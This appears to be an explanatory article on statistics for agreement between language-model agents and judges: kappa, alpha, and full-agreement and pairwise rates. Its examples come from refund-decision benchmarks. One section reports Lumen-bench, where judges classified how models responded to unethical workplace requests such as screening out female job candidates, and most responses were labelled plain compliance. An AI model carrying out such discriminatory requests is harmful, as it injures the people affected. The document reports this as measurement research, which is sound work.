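# Measuring agreement between language-model agents: kappa, full-agreement rates and the meaning of low values

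## How an agent's decision becomes a rating

Agreement between language-model agents is the extent to which several AI models reach the same decisions when given the same cases and the same written rules. Researchers measure it with statistics designed for human raters, such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. In *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ambiguous requests to return goods to a shop, four models all chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases. Agreement may be this low because the rules are unclear, because the models lean in different directions, or because each model decides differently from one attempt to the next. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how the figure was produced.

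### From conversation to outcome

A language model produces text in reply to text. It becomes an agent when a program around it sends some of that text to other software as commands (tool calls), for example to look up an order or issue a refund, and returns the results to the model as further text. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the design that benchmarks for customer-service agents share. The agent works in one domain, such as retail or air travel. It has a database of customers and orders, tools for reading and changing that database, and a policy (a document of rules, limits and procedures). A second language model plays the customer.

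In practice, an agent acting under a policy has the policy text in its input alongside the conversation. Software enforces some of the rules. In the simulated service desks of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the tools reject a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but the agent must work out from the airline's policy how many bags a passenger pays for. A rule like the baggage allowance is enforced only if the model reads and applies it correctly.

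In one DRIP-R case, a customer wants to return three items that arrived 11 days ago: headphones opened and tested for about two hours, a wall adapter used once, and an unopened laptop cover. The policy, which is based on Amazon's, accepts most products within 30 days if they remain in "original or unused condition". The agent looks up the order and asks questions until it closes the case, the customer walks away, or the conversation reaches its length limit. When the agent closes the case, it names a result and gives its reasons. DRIP-R sorts the results into seven categories: full refund, partial refund, refund as a gift card, denial, replacement, escalation to a human, and user abort, where the customer gives up.

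A *scenario* is one case given to every model under the same policy text. A *run* is one model's complete attempt at one scenario. The *outcome* is the category of the agent's final decision.

This last step discards much of what happened in a run. Borkakoty and colleagues print one resolution labelled "full refund" in which the agent accepted a pack of make-up remover cloths and excluded the two other items in the request. Another agent could make the same decision and call it a partial refund, and the data would then show a disagreement where there was none. The labels are also hard to assign from outside the run. A judge model that sorted finished conversations into the seven categories was only 56% accurate.

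Yao and colleagues' program compares the database at the end of the conversation with a single correct end state, so it needs no labels. This works because they rewrote each customer's instructions until only one result was possible, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to check. DRIP-R instead builds each scenario around *policy ambiguity*, which means that the policy text allows more than one defensible reading for a given case. The same wording can be ambiguous in one case and not in another. For example, "unused" is unclear for headphones after two hours of testing but clear for the laptop cover in the same order. Runs can also end differently when the policy is clear. If a customer's instructions omit the preferred payment method, the simulated customer may name a different one each time.

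### The table, and what the categories do to it

Agreement measures start from a table with scenarios as rows, models as columns and outcomes in the cells. Here is a constructed example with five return requests and three models.

| Scenario | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones, tested for two hours | Full refund | Partial refund | Denial |
| Laptop cover, unopened | Full refund | Full refund | Full refund |
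| One faulty T-shirt from a discounted three-pack | Partial refund | Replacement | Full refund |
| Blender, sent back three days after the deadline | Denial | Denial | Escalation |
| Perfume, seal already broken on arrival, says the customer | Gift card refund | Full refund | Partial refund |

Reading along a row shows whether the models agree on a case. Reading down a column shows how one model tends to decide.

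With all seven categories in use, the three models agree on one scenario out of five, the laptop cover. If a researcher records only whether the agent granted the request, by any refund or replacement, or refused it, the models also agree on the T-shirt and the perfume, which makes three out of five. The result for the blender depends on how the researcher treats escalation. If escalation counts as a refusal, because the customer leaves without money, the models agree on four out of five. If the researcher drops scenarios with an escalation, the models agree on three out of four. Models A and B alone go from agreeing on two scenarios out of five to agreeing on all five.

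The models' decisions are the same under each count. Which count is right depends on the purpose. A customer cares whether the refund is full or partial, while a shop that wants to know whether its deadline holds may need only "granted" and "refused". Merging labels has a large effect in real data too. In an airline version of DRIP-R, three runs of GPT-5 did not all receive the same outcome label in 46 of 100 scenarios. That number fell to 23 after Borkakoty and colleagues merged labels that were near-synonyms.

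### Where agreement statistics come from

Content analysts, who sort material such as newspaper articles into categories, needed to show that their results did not depend on who did the sorting. They gave several people the same material and written coding scheme, then measured how often the labels matched. Linguists who annotate texts later faced the same problem. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), Carletta showed that dialogue researchers were using four unrelated measures of reliability, and urged them to adopt kappa from content analysis. She agreed with the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff that such a test should show how well newcomers manage with the written instructions alone, so comparing a novice with the scheme's inventor measures how well the instructions convey what the inventor means.

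About fifty years ago, the US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues. To remedy this, the third edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-III, introduced explicit written criteria for each disorder. Doctors still often disagree. For *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,902 diagnoses of nine written cases from 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Two doctors gave the same diagnosis in roughly 55% of comparisons, even after the researchers had merged related diagnoses, such as two subtypes of schizophrenia.

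All these uses rely on an assumption. *Cross-lingual Opinions and Emotions Mining in Comparable Documents* (2025) states it as follows: if annotations are consistent, the annotators have a similar understanding of the guidelines. This does not imply that inconsistent labels prove the guidelines are at fault, although people often read low values that way. It is just as tempting to do this when the guidelines are a returns policy and the annotators are language models.

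### What changes when the raters are agents

Unlike a coder labeling a fixed article, an agent shapes the case it decides through its questions and tool calls. DRIP-R gives the simulated customer some facts to hold back until the agent asks for them. If one model asks how long the headphones were used and another doesn't, they can reach different outcomes because they have different facts, even if they interpret the policy the same way.

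Clinicians face this difficulty when patients give different answers in two interviews. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* examined why diagnoses differed between a first and a second interview. Different information from the interviewee accounted for 73.2% of the mismatches under one diagnostic manual and 92.2% under another, while errors by the diagnosticians accounted for a small share. Boberg and colleagues used written cases so that every doctor would work from identical information. A table of agent decisions doesn't guarantee that the agents had identical information, so a row where they disagree may reflect the questions they asked.

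Agents can also pass the decision on or never reach one. Across the four models in DRIP-R, 16% of outcomes were escalations and 8% were user aborts. Escalation is a choice by the agent, and often a sensible one when the rule is unclear. In a user abort, the simulated customer ends the conversation before the agent decides. Two aborted runs still count as an agreement because they fall into the same category.

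Repeating the ratings, however, is far easier with models than with people. The eye specialists in *Intra- and interobserver concordance of a new classification system for myopic maculopathy* rated their cases again after six weeks and in a new random order, which made it harder to rate from memory. A model has no memory of earlier runs, and a researcher can run it a hundred times in an afternoon. Every model can also rate every scenario, which leaves no gaps in the table of ratings. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* revisits a classic exercise in which 30 child psychiatrists each diagnosed only three of 27 cases, so most cells of the table were empty.

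Finally, a decision may have no single correct answer to be scored against. In *Assessing System Agreement and Instance Difficulty in the Lexical Sample Tasks* (2002), Pedersen computed kappa for pairs of programs that tried to pick the right sense of an ambiguous word. His tables recorded whether each program was right or wrong, and he warned that two programs can agree closely by making the same mistakes. In DRIP-R, however, several outcomes are defensible in every scenario, so the table can record only what each model chose.

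### Whose agreement?

The same statistics can measure whether models choose alike or whether a model chooses as a person would, and the two results can differ on the same case. For one DRIP-R request, about home goods from several orders, pairs of models agreed 57% of the time, pairs of human annotators 25%, and a model and a human also 25%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the humans ticked every outcome they found plausible while each model had to choose one.

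Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compare models both with one another and with people. They gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of students had received in simulated international crises. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.39 when the students' choices were included. They interpret this as a sign that models resemble one another slightly more than they resemble people, but with roughly a hundred decisions per model, a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence for this. They also note that alignment with the students measures only how similar the choices were, not how good they were.

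Agreement between judge models is separate from agreement between agents. A judge model reads a finished conversation and scores it, for instance from 1 to 5 for how well the agent followed the policy. Judge models therefore label a fixed text, much as raters do in content analysis. When Borkakoty and colleagues had three judge models score the same 320 conversations, Mistral's model gave an average of 4.63 for policy adherence, while GPT-5.4 and Claude gave about 2.6. A gap of that size casts doubt on the scores, but it doesn't affect the 4.2% figure, which counts outcomes that the agents themselves named.

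### Why compare models at all

One reason is fairness to customers. Yao and colleagues ask that an agent behave consistently towards different kinds of users who make the same request. In DRIP-R's simulations, extraverted and neurotic customers did slightly better than agreeable ones. A shop that divided its customers between two models would add another arbitrary difference, which customers could not see.

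GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both of which OpenAI released in 2025, chose the same outcome in only 21.1% of the 98 deliberately difficult DRIP-R scenarios used for this comparison. A shop that replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 would therefore have seen different outcomes in about four out of five of these cases, even with the same policy. Not all of the difference would be due to the switch, because GPT-5 often reaches a different outcome when it is run again on the same scenario.

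The third use is closest to the old one in content analysis. Scenarios where models disagree may help a firm find clauses that need rewriting. There is some evidence that rewriting helps. On 80 scenarios, adding a definite rule for each ambiguity raised the agents' policy-adherence scores by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. But a judge model gave those scores for how well each decision fit the policy, so two models could both improve and still choose different outcomes.

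## Pairwise rates, unanimity and what chance alone would give

The same table of outcomes can give several agreement rates that differ widely. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of scenarios on which two models reach the same outcome. In the constructed example of five return requests, models A and B agreed on the laptop cover and the blender, so their pairwise agreement is 2/5. Model C agreed with each of them only on the laptop cover, so its pairwise agreement with each is 1/5. The *mean pairwise agreement* is the average over the three pairs, 4/15 or about 27%.

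Working along the rows gives the same figure. When n of the m models choose an outcome, they form n(n − 1)/2 agreeing pairs, out of m(m − 1)/2 pairs in all. The agreement on one scenario is therefore:

(sum of n(n − 1) over all outcomes) ÷ (m(m − 1))

For the blender, where two of three models chose denial, this is (2 × 1) ÷ (3 × 2) = 1/3. The average over all scenarios is again the mean pairwise agreement. *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) gives the two-category version of this formula, which dates back to the statistician Joseph Fleiss in 1971.

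The stricter *full-agreement rate* is the share of scenarios on which all m models reach the same outcome. In the example, they all agree only on the laptop cover, so the rate is 1/5. *Majority agreement* is the share of scenarios on which more than half of the models reach the same outcome. This adds the blender, so the rate is 2/5. The pairwise, full-agreement and majority rates are identical for two models but can differ for three or more.

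### Five patterns for four models

Four models form six pairs, and their decisions on a scenario can fall into only five patterns.

| Pattern | What happens | Agreeing pairs | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All four choose the same outcome | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| 3–1 | Three agree, one differs | 3 of 6 | 1/2 |
| 2–2 | Two agree on one outcome, two on another | 2 of 6 | 1/3 |
| 2–1–1 | Two agree, the others each differ | 1 of 6 | 1/6 |
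| 1–1–1–1 | Four different outcomes | 0 of 6 | 0 |

Borkakoty and colleagues sort the DRIP-R scenarios by the number of distinct outcomes. One outcome is full agreement (4.2% of scenarios), two or three are "partial agreement" (82.4%), and four are full disagreement (13.3%). Partial agreement includes 3–1, 2–2 and 2–1–1 splits, and pairwise agreement is three times as high in a 3–1 split as in a 2–1–1 split. If every partial agreement were 2–1–1, the mean pairwise agreement would be 4.2% + 82.4%/6, or about 18%. If every one were 3–1, it would be 4.2% + 82.4%/2, or about 45%. The range for majority agreement is even wider, from 4.2% to 86.6%, so a shop that planned to run four models and follow the majority could not tell from these percentages whether there would usually be one.

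With three raters, the numbers of items with full, partial and no agreement are enough to calculate mean pairwise agreement, because each group contains only one pattern. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), three judge models sorted 607 responses from tool-calling models into four classes. All three agreed on 553 responses, exactly two agreed on 53, and each judge gave a different label on one. A 2–1 split has one agreeing pair out of three, so the mean pairwise agreement is (553 + 53/3) ÷ 607, or 94%.

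Some pairwise rates are available for DRIP-R's subsample of 98 scenarios. GPT-4.1 agreed with Alibaba's open model Qwen on 41.7% of them, about twice its 21.1% agreement with GPT-5. Pairs of models from different developers averaged 26.7%.

### What unrelated decisions would produce

Some agreement would occur even if the models ignored the customer's request. *Chance agreement* is the agreement expected if decisions were unrelated to the scenario and only the outcome shares, meaning how often each outcome occurs overall, stayed the same. Suppose each model drew its decision from an urn in which 34% of the balls read "full refund", 18% "denial", and so on. Two models would both draw a full refund with probability 0.34 × 0.34, and both draw a denial with probability 0.18 × 0.18. Adding up these products over all outcomes gives the chance rate for two models:

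p₁² + p₂² + … + p₇²

If m models draw independently from the same distribution of outcomes, the chance that they all draw a particular outcome is that outcome's share raised to the power m. The chance of full agreement is the sum of these probabilities over all outcomes.

Pooled over the four DRIP-R models, the shares are 34% full refund, 18% denial, 16% escalation, 13% partial refund, 8% user abort and 6% replacement. The remaining 5% is probably mostly gift-card refunds, the one category missing from the list, and counts here as a single outcome. This choice has little effect, because 0.05² adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the two-model rate and almost nothing to the others. The squared shares sum to 0.203, so two models would agree on about 20% of scenarios by chance. Three models would all agree on about 5%, and four on about 1.5%.

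The chance of four different outcomes takes more steps. For each of the 35 ways to pick four outcomes out of seven, the four shares have to be multiplied together and then by 24, the number of ways to assign four outcomes to four models. The total is about 23%. Similar counting gives the other patterns:

| Pattern | Expected by chance | Observed in DRIP-R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| 3–1 | 14.7% | part of the 82.4% |
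| 2–2 | 7.7% | part of the 82.4% |
| 2–1–1 | 52.8% | part of the 82.4% |
| 1–1–1–1 | 23.1% | 13.3% |

In 400 scenarios, chance would produce about six full agreements, and DRIP-R has about 17. Chance would also produce about 93 scenarios with four different outcomes, compared with about 53 in DRIP-R. Full agreement is therefore low but nearly three times the chance level, and complete disagreement is well below chance. Something about the requests leads the models to choose the same outcomes more often than chance would. The strength of this evidence is less clear, because each request appears ten times with different customers and a few easy requests could account for most of the 17 full agreements.

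"Partial agreement" is the least informative of the three labels. Some but not all models agree on 82.4% of scenarios, but four models drawing their answers at random from the urn would partially agree on 75%.

Full refunds account for 87% of the rate at which four models would all agree by chance, because raising the shares to the fourth power shrinks the small ones far more than the large one. In 400 scenarios, chance alone would give on average about five unanimous full refunds but fewer than 0.5 unanimous denials. A few unanimous denials would therefore be much better evidence that the models read the policy alike than a few unanimous refunds.

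Two unrelated models with the pooled shares would agree 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed hardly more often than that, at 21.1%, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen agreed at twice the chance rate. On the request about the discounted three-pack of T-shirts, pairs of models agreed only 10% of the time, half the chance rate. Agreement can fall below chance on a single request if each model tends to give every customer the same answer, but that answer differs between models.

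### If the models do not share the same outcome shares

All of these chance rates assume that every model has the pooled shares, but one model may be generous and another strict. A more general calculation multiplies the raters' own shares for each outcome, then adds the products. Warrens (2012), in *On the Equivalence of Multirater Kappas Based on 2-Agreement and 3-Agreement*, applies it to four pathologists who judged 30 images of breast tissue as atypical or not. The first pathologist called 14 of the images atypical and the second only 10. Based on their individual shares, all four would agree on 16% of the images by chance, compared with the 83% on which they actually agreed.

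For DRIP-R, such differences could only lower the 1.5%. If the average of four numbers is fixed, their product is largest when they are equal. Suppose two models gave full refunds in 60% of scenarios and the other two in 8%. The average would still be 34%, but the probability of all four choosing a full refund by chance would drop from 1.3% to 0.2%. The same holds for every other outcome, so chance alone would give at most 1.5%, and the observed 4.2% is above that however the models' shares differ.

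The mean pairwise rate of 20% is likewise an upper limit, but only for the average over all pairs, so a particular pair can exceed it. Two models that each gave full refunds 60% of the time would agree on 36% of scenarios through full refunds alone, even if neither model's choices depended on the request. GPT-4.1 and Qwen may therefore agree on 41.7% of scenarios partly because both often choose the same outcome. If the models favoured different outcomes, they would agree less often, and the expected share of scenarios with four different outcomes would usually rise. For two raters, Cohen's kappa accounts for such preferences by calculating chance agreement from how often each rater chose each outcome.

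### What a full-agreement rate can be compared with

Adding a model to a comparison can never raise the full-agreement rate on the same scenarios, because whenever five models agree, any four of them also agree. Among Warrens's pathologists, average agreement falls from 91% for pairs to 86% for groups of three and 83% for all four. The rate expected by chance falls much faster, from 52% to 28% to 16%. A full-agreement rate of 20% would therefore be well below chance for two of these pathologists but slightly above chance for all four.

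The full-agreement rate can be much lower than the mean pairwise rate, even when models mostly agree. In *Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models* (2026), six models judged 190 pairings of literary characters with roles. Mean pairwise agreement was 82.0%, but all six models agreed on only 59.5% of the pairings. The full-agreement rate cannot be higher than the rate for the pair that agrees least. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared twelve models on 50 clinical decisions and found pairwise rates between 60% and 92%, so all twelve agreed on at most 60% of the decisions, and possibly far fewer.

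A single erratic model can make the full-agreement rate very low. If three models always agreed and a fourth matched them on 4% of scenarios, full agreement would be 4%, close to the DRIP-R figure, while mean pairwise agreement would be 52%. DRIP-R can't be this extreme, because four different outcomes occurred in 13.3% of its scenarios, but a milder version, in which three models usually agree, is possible. The simplest check is to leave out one model at a time and recompute the rate for the other three. A large rise when one particular model is left out identifies that model as the source of the low rate. A small rise is not evidence of this, since three models agree by chance more often than four do.

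Finer categories also lower the rate, just as merging categories raised it for the five return requests. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reran agents on the same cases, including some where the agent had to handle data-processing errors. Anthropic's Sonnet used the same set of tools in every run on 56% of these cases, but in the same order on only 26%.

Chance agreement depends on how evenly the models use the categories, as well as on the number of categories. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had agents choose among ten arbitrary letters in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose the letters about equally often. Two such agents match by chance 10% of the time, and four match 0.1% of the time. If the seven DRIP-R outcomes were equally common, the chance rate for four models would be 0.3% instead of 1.5%.

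Published rates of unanimity vary widely, partly for these reasons. The three judges in *Lumen-bench* agreed on 91.1% of responses. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when an agent should ask before acting, three annotators chose among four options for each of 156 scenarios. All three agreed on 79 scenarios (51%), and at least two agreed on 96%. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had four models decide which rules software can check mechanically and which need judgment. The models disagreed on 65% of the rules taken from the EU's AI Act, 52% of those from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, 33% of rules for AI agents and 23% of synthetic ones. If any split among the four counts as disagreement, full agreement ranges from 35% to 77%. The same models judged all four sets of rules, so these figures can be compared with one another, but they can't be fairly compared with results from DRIP-R,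 where the models had seven outcomes to choose from and each held its own conversation with the customer.

Different measures can rank the same models differently. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) put each of 756 game scenarios to a model five times. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer all five times in 66.9% of scenarios, compared with 61.4% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was slightly ahead on the average share of answers that matched the most common one, with 87.2% against 86.5%. GPT-5-mini more often had no majority answer, which lowered its average.

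The comparison most likely to mislead is between a full-agreement rate and a pairwise one. Borkakoty and colleagues note that repeated runs of the same model agreed far more often than the four models did, but they compare pairwise rates of 28.6% to 69.5% for the runs with a full-agreement rate of 4.2% for the four models. Much of that gap comes from the change of measure. Models drawing at random from the pooled shares would have a pairwise rate of 20% and a full-agreement rate of 1.5%, without any difference in behaviour. Measured pairwise, runs of the same model agreed 44.7% of the time on average, against 26.7% for models from different developers. That difference is less than twofold, while the original comparison suggests more than tenfold.

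The same mistake is easy to make with the airline version of DRIP-R. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 chose different outcomes in 47% of its scenarios, so they agreed in 53%. With only two models, the full-agreement rate and the pairwise rate are the same, and the 53% should be compared with the same pair's retail agreement rate of 21.1%. Part of the difference may still come from the categories, because the airline version has its own set of outcomes.

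## Cohen's kappa and the measures related to it

GPT-4.1 and Qwen agreed on 41.7% of the DRIP-R subsample, perhaps partly because both often choose one particular outcome. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement beyond what would be expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses each outcome.

Suppose that models A and B decide the same 100 return requests, and that the only outcomes are refund, denial and escalation. This constructed table counts the requests by the pair of outcomes they received:

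| | B refunds | B denies | B escalates | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refunds | 25 | 8 | 17 | 50 |
| A denies | 3 | 18 | 9 | 30 |
| A escalates | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Total for B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

The models agree on the requests along the diagonal, 25 + 18 + 14 = 57, so the observed agreement is 0.57. For chance agreement, multiply A's share for each outcome by B's share for the same outcome, and add the products:

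0.50 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.32

Kappa compares the two figures:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.57 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 0.25 ÷ 0.68, or 0.37. Unrelated decisions would match on about 32 requests, which leaves room for 68 more matches. The models achieved 25 of those 68.

Kappa is 1 when the models agree on every request, which is possible only if their outcome shares are identical. It is 0 when they agree exactly as often as their outcome shares would produce by chance, even if that is very often. A negative value means that they agree less often than that. This could happen if A refunded damaged goods and denied late returns while B did the opposite, though in a small sample it can also be due to chance. With the shares in this table, two models that never agreed would have a kappa of −0.32 ÷ 0.68, or −0.47.

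### What to count as chance

Artstein and Poesio (2008) show in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two measures older than Cohen's 1960 kappa have the same form and also assume that the raters decide independently. The older measures differ from kappa only in the outcome shares they use to calculate chance agreement.

| Measure | Outcome shares under chance | Chance agreement | Value for the 100 requests |
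|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S (1954) | Every outcome is equally likely | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Scott's pi (1955) | Both models have the average shares: 40% refund, 30% denial, 30% escalation | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Cohen's kappa (1960) | Each model keeps its own shares | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Chance agreement in S depends only on the number of categories, so adding unused categories inflates S. If the form on which the agents record their decisions listed seven outcomes, and the models still used only three, chance agreement would fall to 1/7 and S would rise to 0.50, even though every customer would have received the same decision. Some statisticians defend equal shares as the best assumption when nobody knows how common each category is. Artstein and Poesio reply that researchers can estimate the shares from the decisions themselves, as pi and kappa do.

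Pi and kappa are close here because the models' shares are not very different. The two measures differ more when one model grants refunds much more often than the other. Suppose one model refunds 80 of 100 requests and another refunds only 40, all of them among the 80. The models agree on 60 requests. For kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 44 requests, which gives a value of 0.29. Pi uses the average refund rate of 60% for both models, which raises the expected agreement to 52 and gives a value of 0.17. Kappa is higher because its chance calculation uses each model's own refund rate and so allows for part of the difference between them.

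Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider it a serious fault that kappa makes allowance for some systematic disagreement between raters. They regard all such disagreement as evidence that the data are unreliable, and think a reliability measure should count it in full. They also object that, for the same observed agreement, kappa is lower when the raters match in how often they use each category.

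Artstein and Poesio think this second criticism is overstated, because observed and chance agreement come from the same decisions, so raters with similar shares will usually also agree more. They illustrate a different use for kappa with an investor who consults an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst. The two will often disagree, so their advice is hard to reproduce, and pi reflects that. But when both recommend the same stock, the investor has more reason to trust the recommendation than if it came from two analysts who share an outlook, and kappa gives some credit for this.

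The analogy also applies to the generous and the strict model. If both refund a request, the decision probably doesn't depend on generosity. But a shop that replaces one model with the other will see its refunds halve or double, and it can tell which only from the outcome shares, not from either coefficient.

### Several models and missing decisions

In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended pi to any number of raters. Observed agreement is the mean pairwise agreement, and chance agreement is the sum of the squared outcome shares, with each share pooled over all raters. For the earlier table of five return requests and three models, the mean pairwise agreement was 4/15, or 0.267. The 15 decisions were six full refunds, three partial refunds, three denials, and one each of replacement, gift-card refund and escalation. Chance agreement is therefore (36 + 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 225 = 0.253. This gives a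 Fleiss' kappa of 0.02, which means the models agreed hardly more often than their outcome shares would produce by chance.

The same calculation puts Fleiss' kappa for the four models in DRIP-R between −0.03 and 0.31. The published results are compatible with a mean pairwise agreement from 18% to 45%, and the pooled shares give a chance agreement of about 20%. In the subsample, pairs of models from different developers agreed 26.7% of the time on average, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.08 if the pooled shares also hold there.

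Fleiss called his measure kappa, although it generalises pi, and the name has caused confusion ever since. The kappa that Carletta recommended to dialogue researchers was in effect Fleiss' measure. There is also a true extension of Cohen's kappa, which uses each rater's own category shares. The choice between the two matters less as the number of raters grows, and Artstein and Poesio found hardly any difference in an annotation study with 18 people. A paper that reports "kappa" for only two or three models should specify which measure it used.

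Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

When all disagreements count equally, alpha treats chance agreement the same way as Fleiss' kappa but adds a correction for small samples. For the 100 requests, alpha is 0.352 and pi is 0.348. The correction is larger for the five requests and three models, where alpha is 0.08 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.02.

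One of alpha's main advantages is that it allows missing decisions, because a scenario counts as long as at least two models decided it. A researcher could therefore treat the 8% of DRIP-R outcomes in which the simulated customer gave up as missing decisions instead of a seventh kind of outcome. Two abandoned conversations would then no longer count as agreement. But if customers give up mostly on the hardest requests, the remaining decisions would come disproportionately from easy ones, and alpha would not show this.

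Alpha also works for any scale, from unordered categories to measured quantities, given a rule for how far apart two values are. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate both advantages with five people who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Only 159 of the 200 possible ratings existed. Alpha was 0.48 when any two different ratings counted as a complete disagreement. It rose to 0.76 when the calculation accounted for the order of the ratings, because most raters who disagreed were only one step apart.

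### Do refund, escalation and denial form an order?

In 1968, Cohen published weighted kappa, a version of kappa for graded disagreements. It assigns each pair of outcomes a weight, from 0 for the same outcome to 1 for the most serious disagreement. It has the same form as alpha but calculates chance disagreement from each rater's own shares.

Suppose a researcher places escalation halfway between refund and denial. In the table of 100 requests, the 11 cases where one model refunds and the other denies count as full disagreements. The 19 cases split between refund and escalation and the 13 split between denial and escalation count as half. The observed disagreement is (11 + 9.5 + 6.5) ÷ 100 = 0.27. Applying the same weights to the models' outcome shares gives an expected disagreement of 0.46, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.27 ÷ 0.46 = 0.41.

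The order is questionable, though. Refund, partial refund and denial can be ranked by how much money the customer receives, but escalation has no place on that scale because nobody has yet decided the amount. It belongs in the middle if a human colleague is about as likely to pay as not, but a customer who has already waited two weeks might consider it worse than a prompt denial. If escalation is ranked below denial, weighted kappa drops to 0.34, so the choice of order alone can move the value above or below the unweighted 0.37. Replacements and gift-card refunds, two more of the DRIP-R outcomes, are also hard to rank. A replacement may be worth anything from nothing to the full price, depending on how much the customer wants the item.

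It may be better to treat escalation as a separate decision about who decides. Model A escalates 20 of the 100 requests and model B escalates 40, with 14 in common. They agree on whether to escalate in 68 cases, against 56 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.27. Both models decide 54 requests themselves and agree on 43 of these, with a kappa of 0.59 for refund against denial.

These two values are far more useful than 0.37 because they suggest that the models apply the refund rules fairly similarly but differ on when a case is too uncertain to decide alone. A shop would therefore clarify when to escalate rather than rewrite the return conditions. However, the 0.59 probably overstates the models' agreement on refunds, since requests that neither of them escalated are likely to be the easier ones.

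### Named models or a sample of possible agents

Artstein and Poesio advise choosing the coefficient by its purpose rather than by how much the raters differ in how often they use each category. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance between these particular raters, while pi, Fleiss' kappa and alpha correct for that expected between any two raters of the kind in the study.

Cohen's kappa therefore suits a comparison of named models. If a firm wants to know whether GPT-5 distinguishes between requests in the same way as GPT-4.1, each model's outcome shares are part of what is being compared. Four models give six pairwise kappas, which can show that one model differs from the others, a difference that a single average would hide. If the firm only wants to know what share of customers would receive a different outcome after switching models, it needs no chance correction,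 because that share is one minus the pairwise agreement.

Fleiss' kappa or alpha fits when the models stand in for agents in general, for instance when a researcher asks whether a policy text leads to the same decisions whichever model applies it. The researcher then wants differences in strictness between models to count as variation. This use limits the choice of models, because Hayes and Krippendorff require raters who work independently and are common enough to be found elsewhere. Models run separately are independent in the sense that none receives another's decision. But a handful of commercial models trained on much the same text are not a random sample of all possible agents, and they may agree more closely than a wider selection would.

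### Three judges and 607 responses

*Lumen-bench* is a real example with more than two raters. Each of its three judge models classified responses to unethical workplace requests, such as one to filter out female job candidates. The categories were complying, complying while objecting in words, redirecting the request and ambiguous behavior.

Their full-agreement rate was 91.1% and their mean pairwise agreement 94.0%. *Lumen-bench* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78.

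These figures imply a chance agreement of about 73%, which is high because one class dominates. Of the 16,822 benchmark responses that contained a substantive tool call, the main judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, labelled 86% as plain compliance. Two judges who labelled responses at random in the same proportions as o4-mini would agree 75% of the time. In the sample of 607, the judges' agreement was 21 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 27.

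Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges is 0.83 for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, 0.78 for Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.74 for o4-mini and Gemini. The average is again 0.78, as one would expect if the judges use each category at similar rates. Their counts for the class of verbal objections support this: 53 for o4-mini, 50 for Opus and 42 for Gemini.

As a check against human judgement, one of the researchers labelled 83 responses without knowing which model had produced them. This person and o4-mini agreed on whether a response was harmful in 89.2% of cases, nearly five points below the judges' agreement with one another. Kappa was still 0.78, the same as between the judges, because chance agreement was only 50%. The researchers had drawn the 83 responses from all four of o4-mini's classes, so harmful and harmless ones were about equally common. On the four-class labels, the human and o4-mini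 agreed in 75.9% of cases, giving a kappa of 0.67.

The two values of 0.78 are therefore hard to compare. They come from different questions, one with four classes and the other with two, and from different mixtures of responses. Selecting more varied cases lowers chance agreement and can change kappa even if how the judges read a given response doesn't change.

### Do raters ever agree by chance?

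The case for correcting raw agreement is that the figure depends on the categories as well as the raters, especially when one category is very common. Artstein and Poesio describe a dialogue in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators who each assigned the labels in these proportions would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

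Hayes and Krippendorff add that 0% agreement doesn't mark the absence of reliability, because two independent raters would almost never disagree on everything. This makes it hard to know what 60% agreement means. On a chance-corrected measure, zero means that the raters agree only as often as expected by chance.

Critics object that kappa corrects for guessing when raters do not guess. *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen’s Kappa* gives figures for 94 schoolchildren in Derbyshire who answered a questionnaire and an interview about whether they had ever smoked a cigarette. Their two answers matched in 91.5% of cases. Chance agreement is 57%, which gives a kappa of 0.80. But most of the children presumably remembered whether they had smoked, so subtracting 57% as chance agreement seems to misdescribe how they answered.

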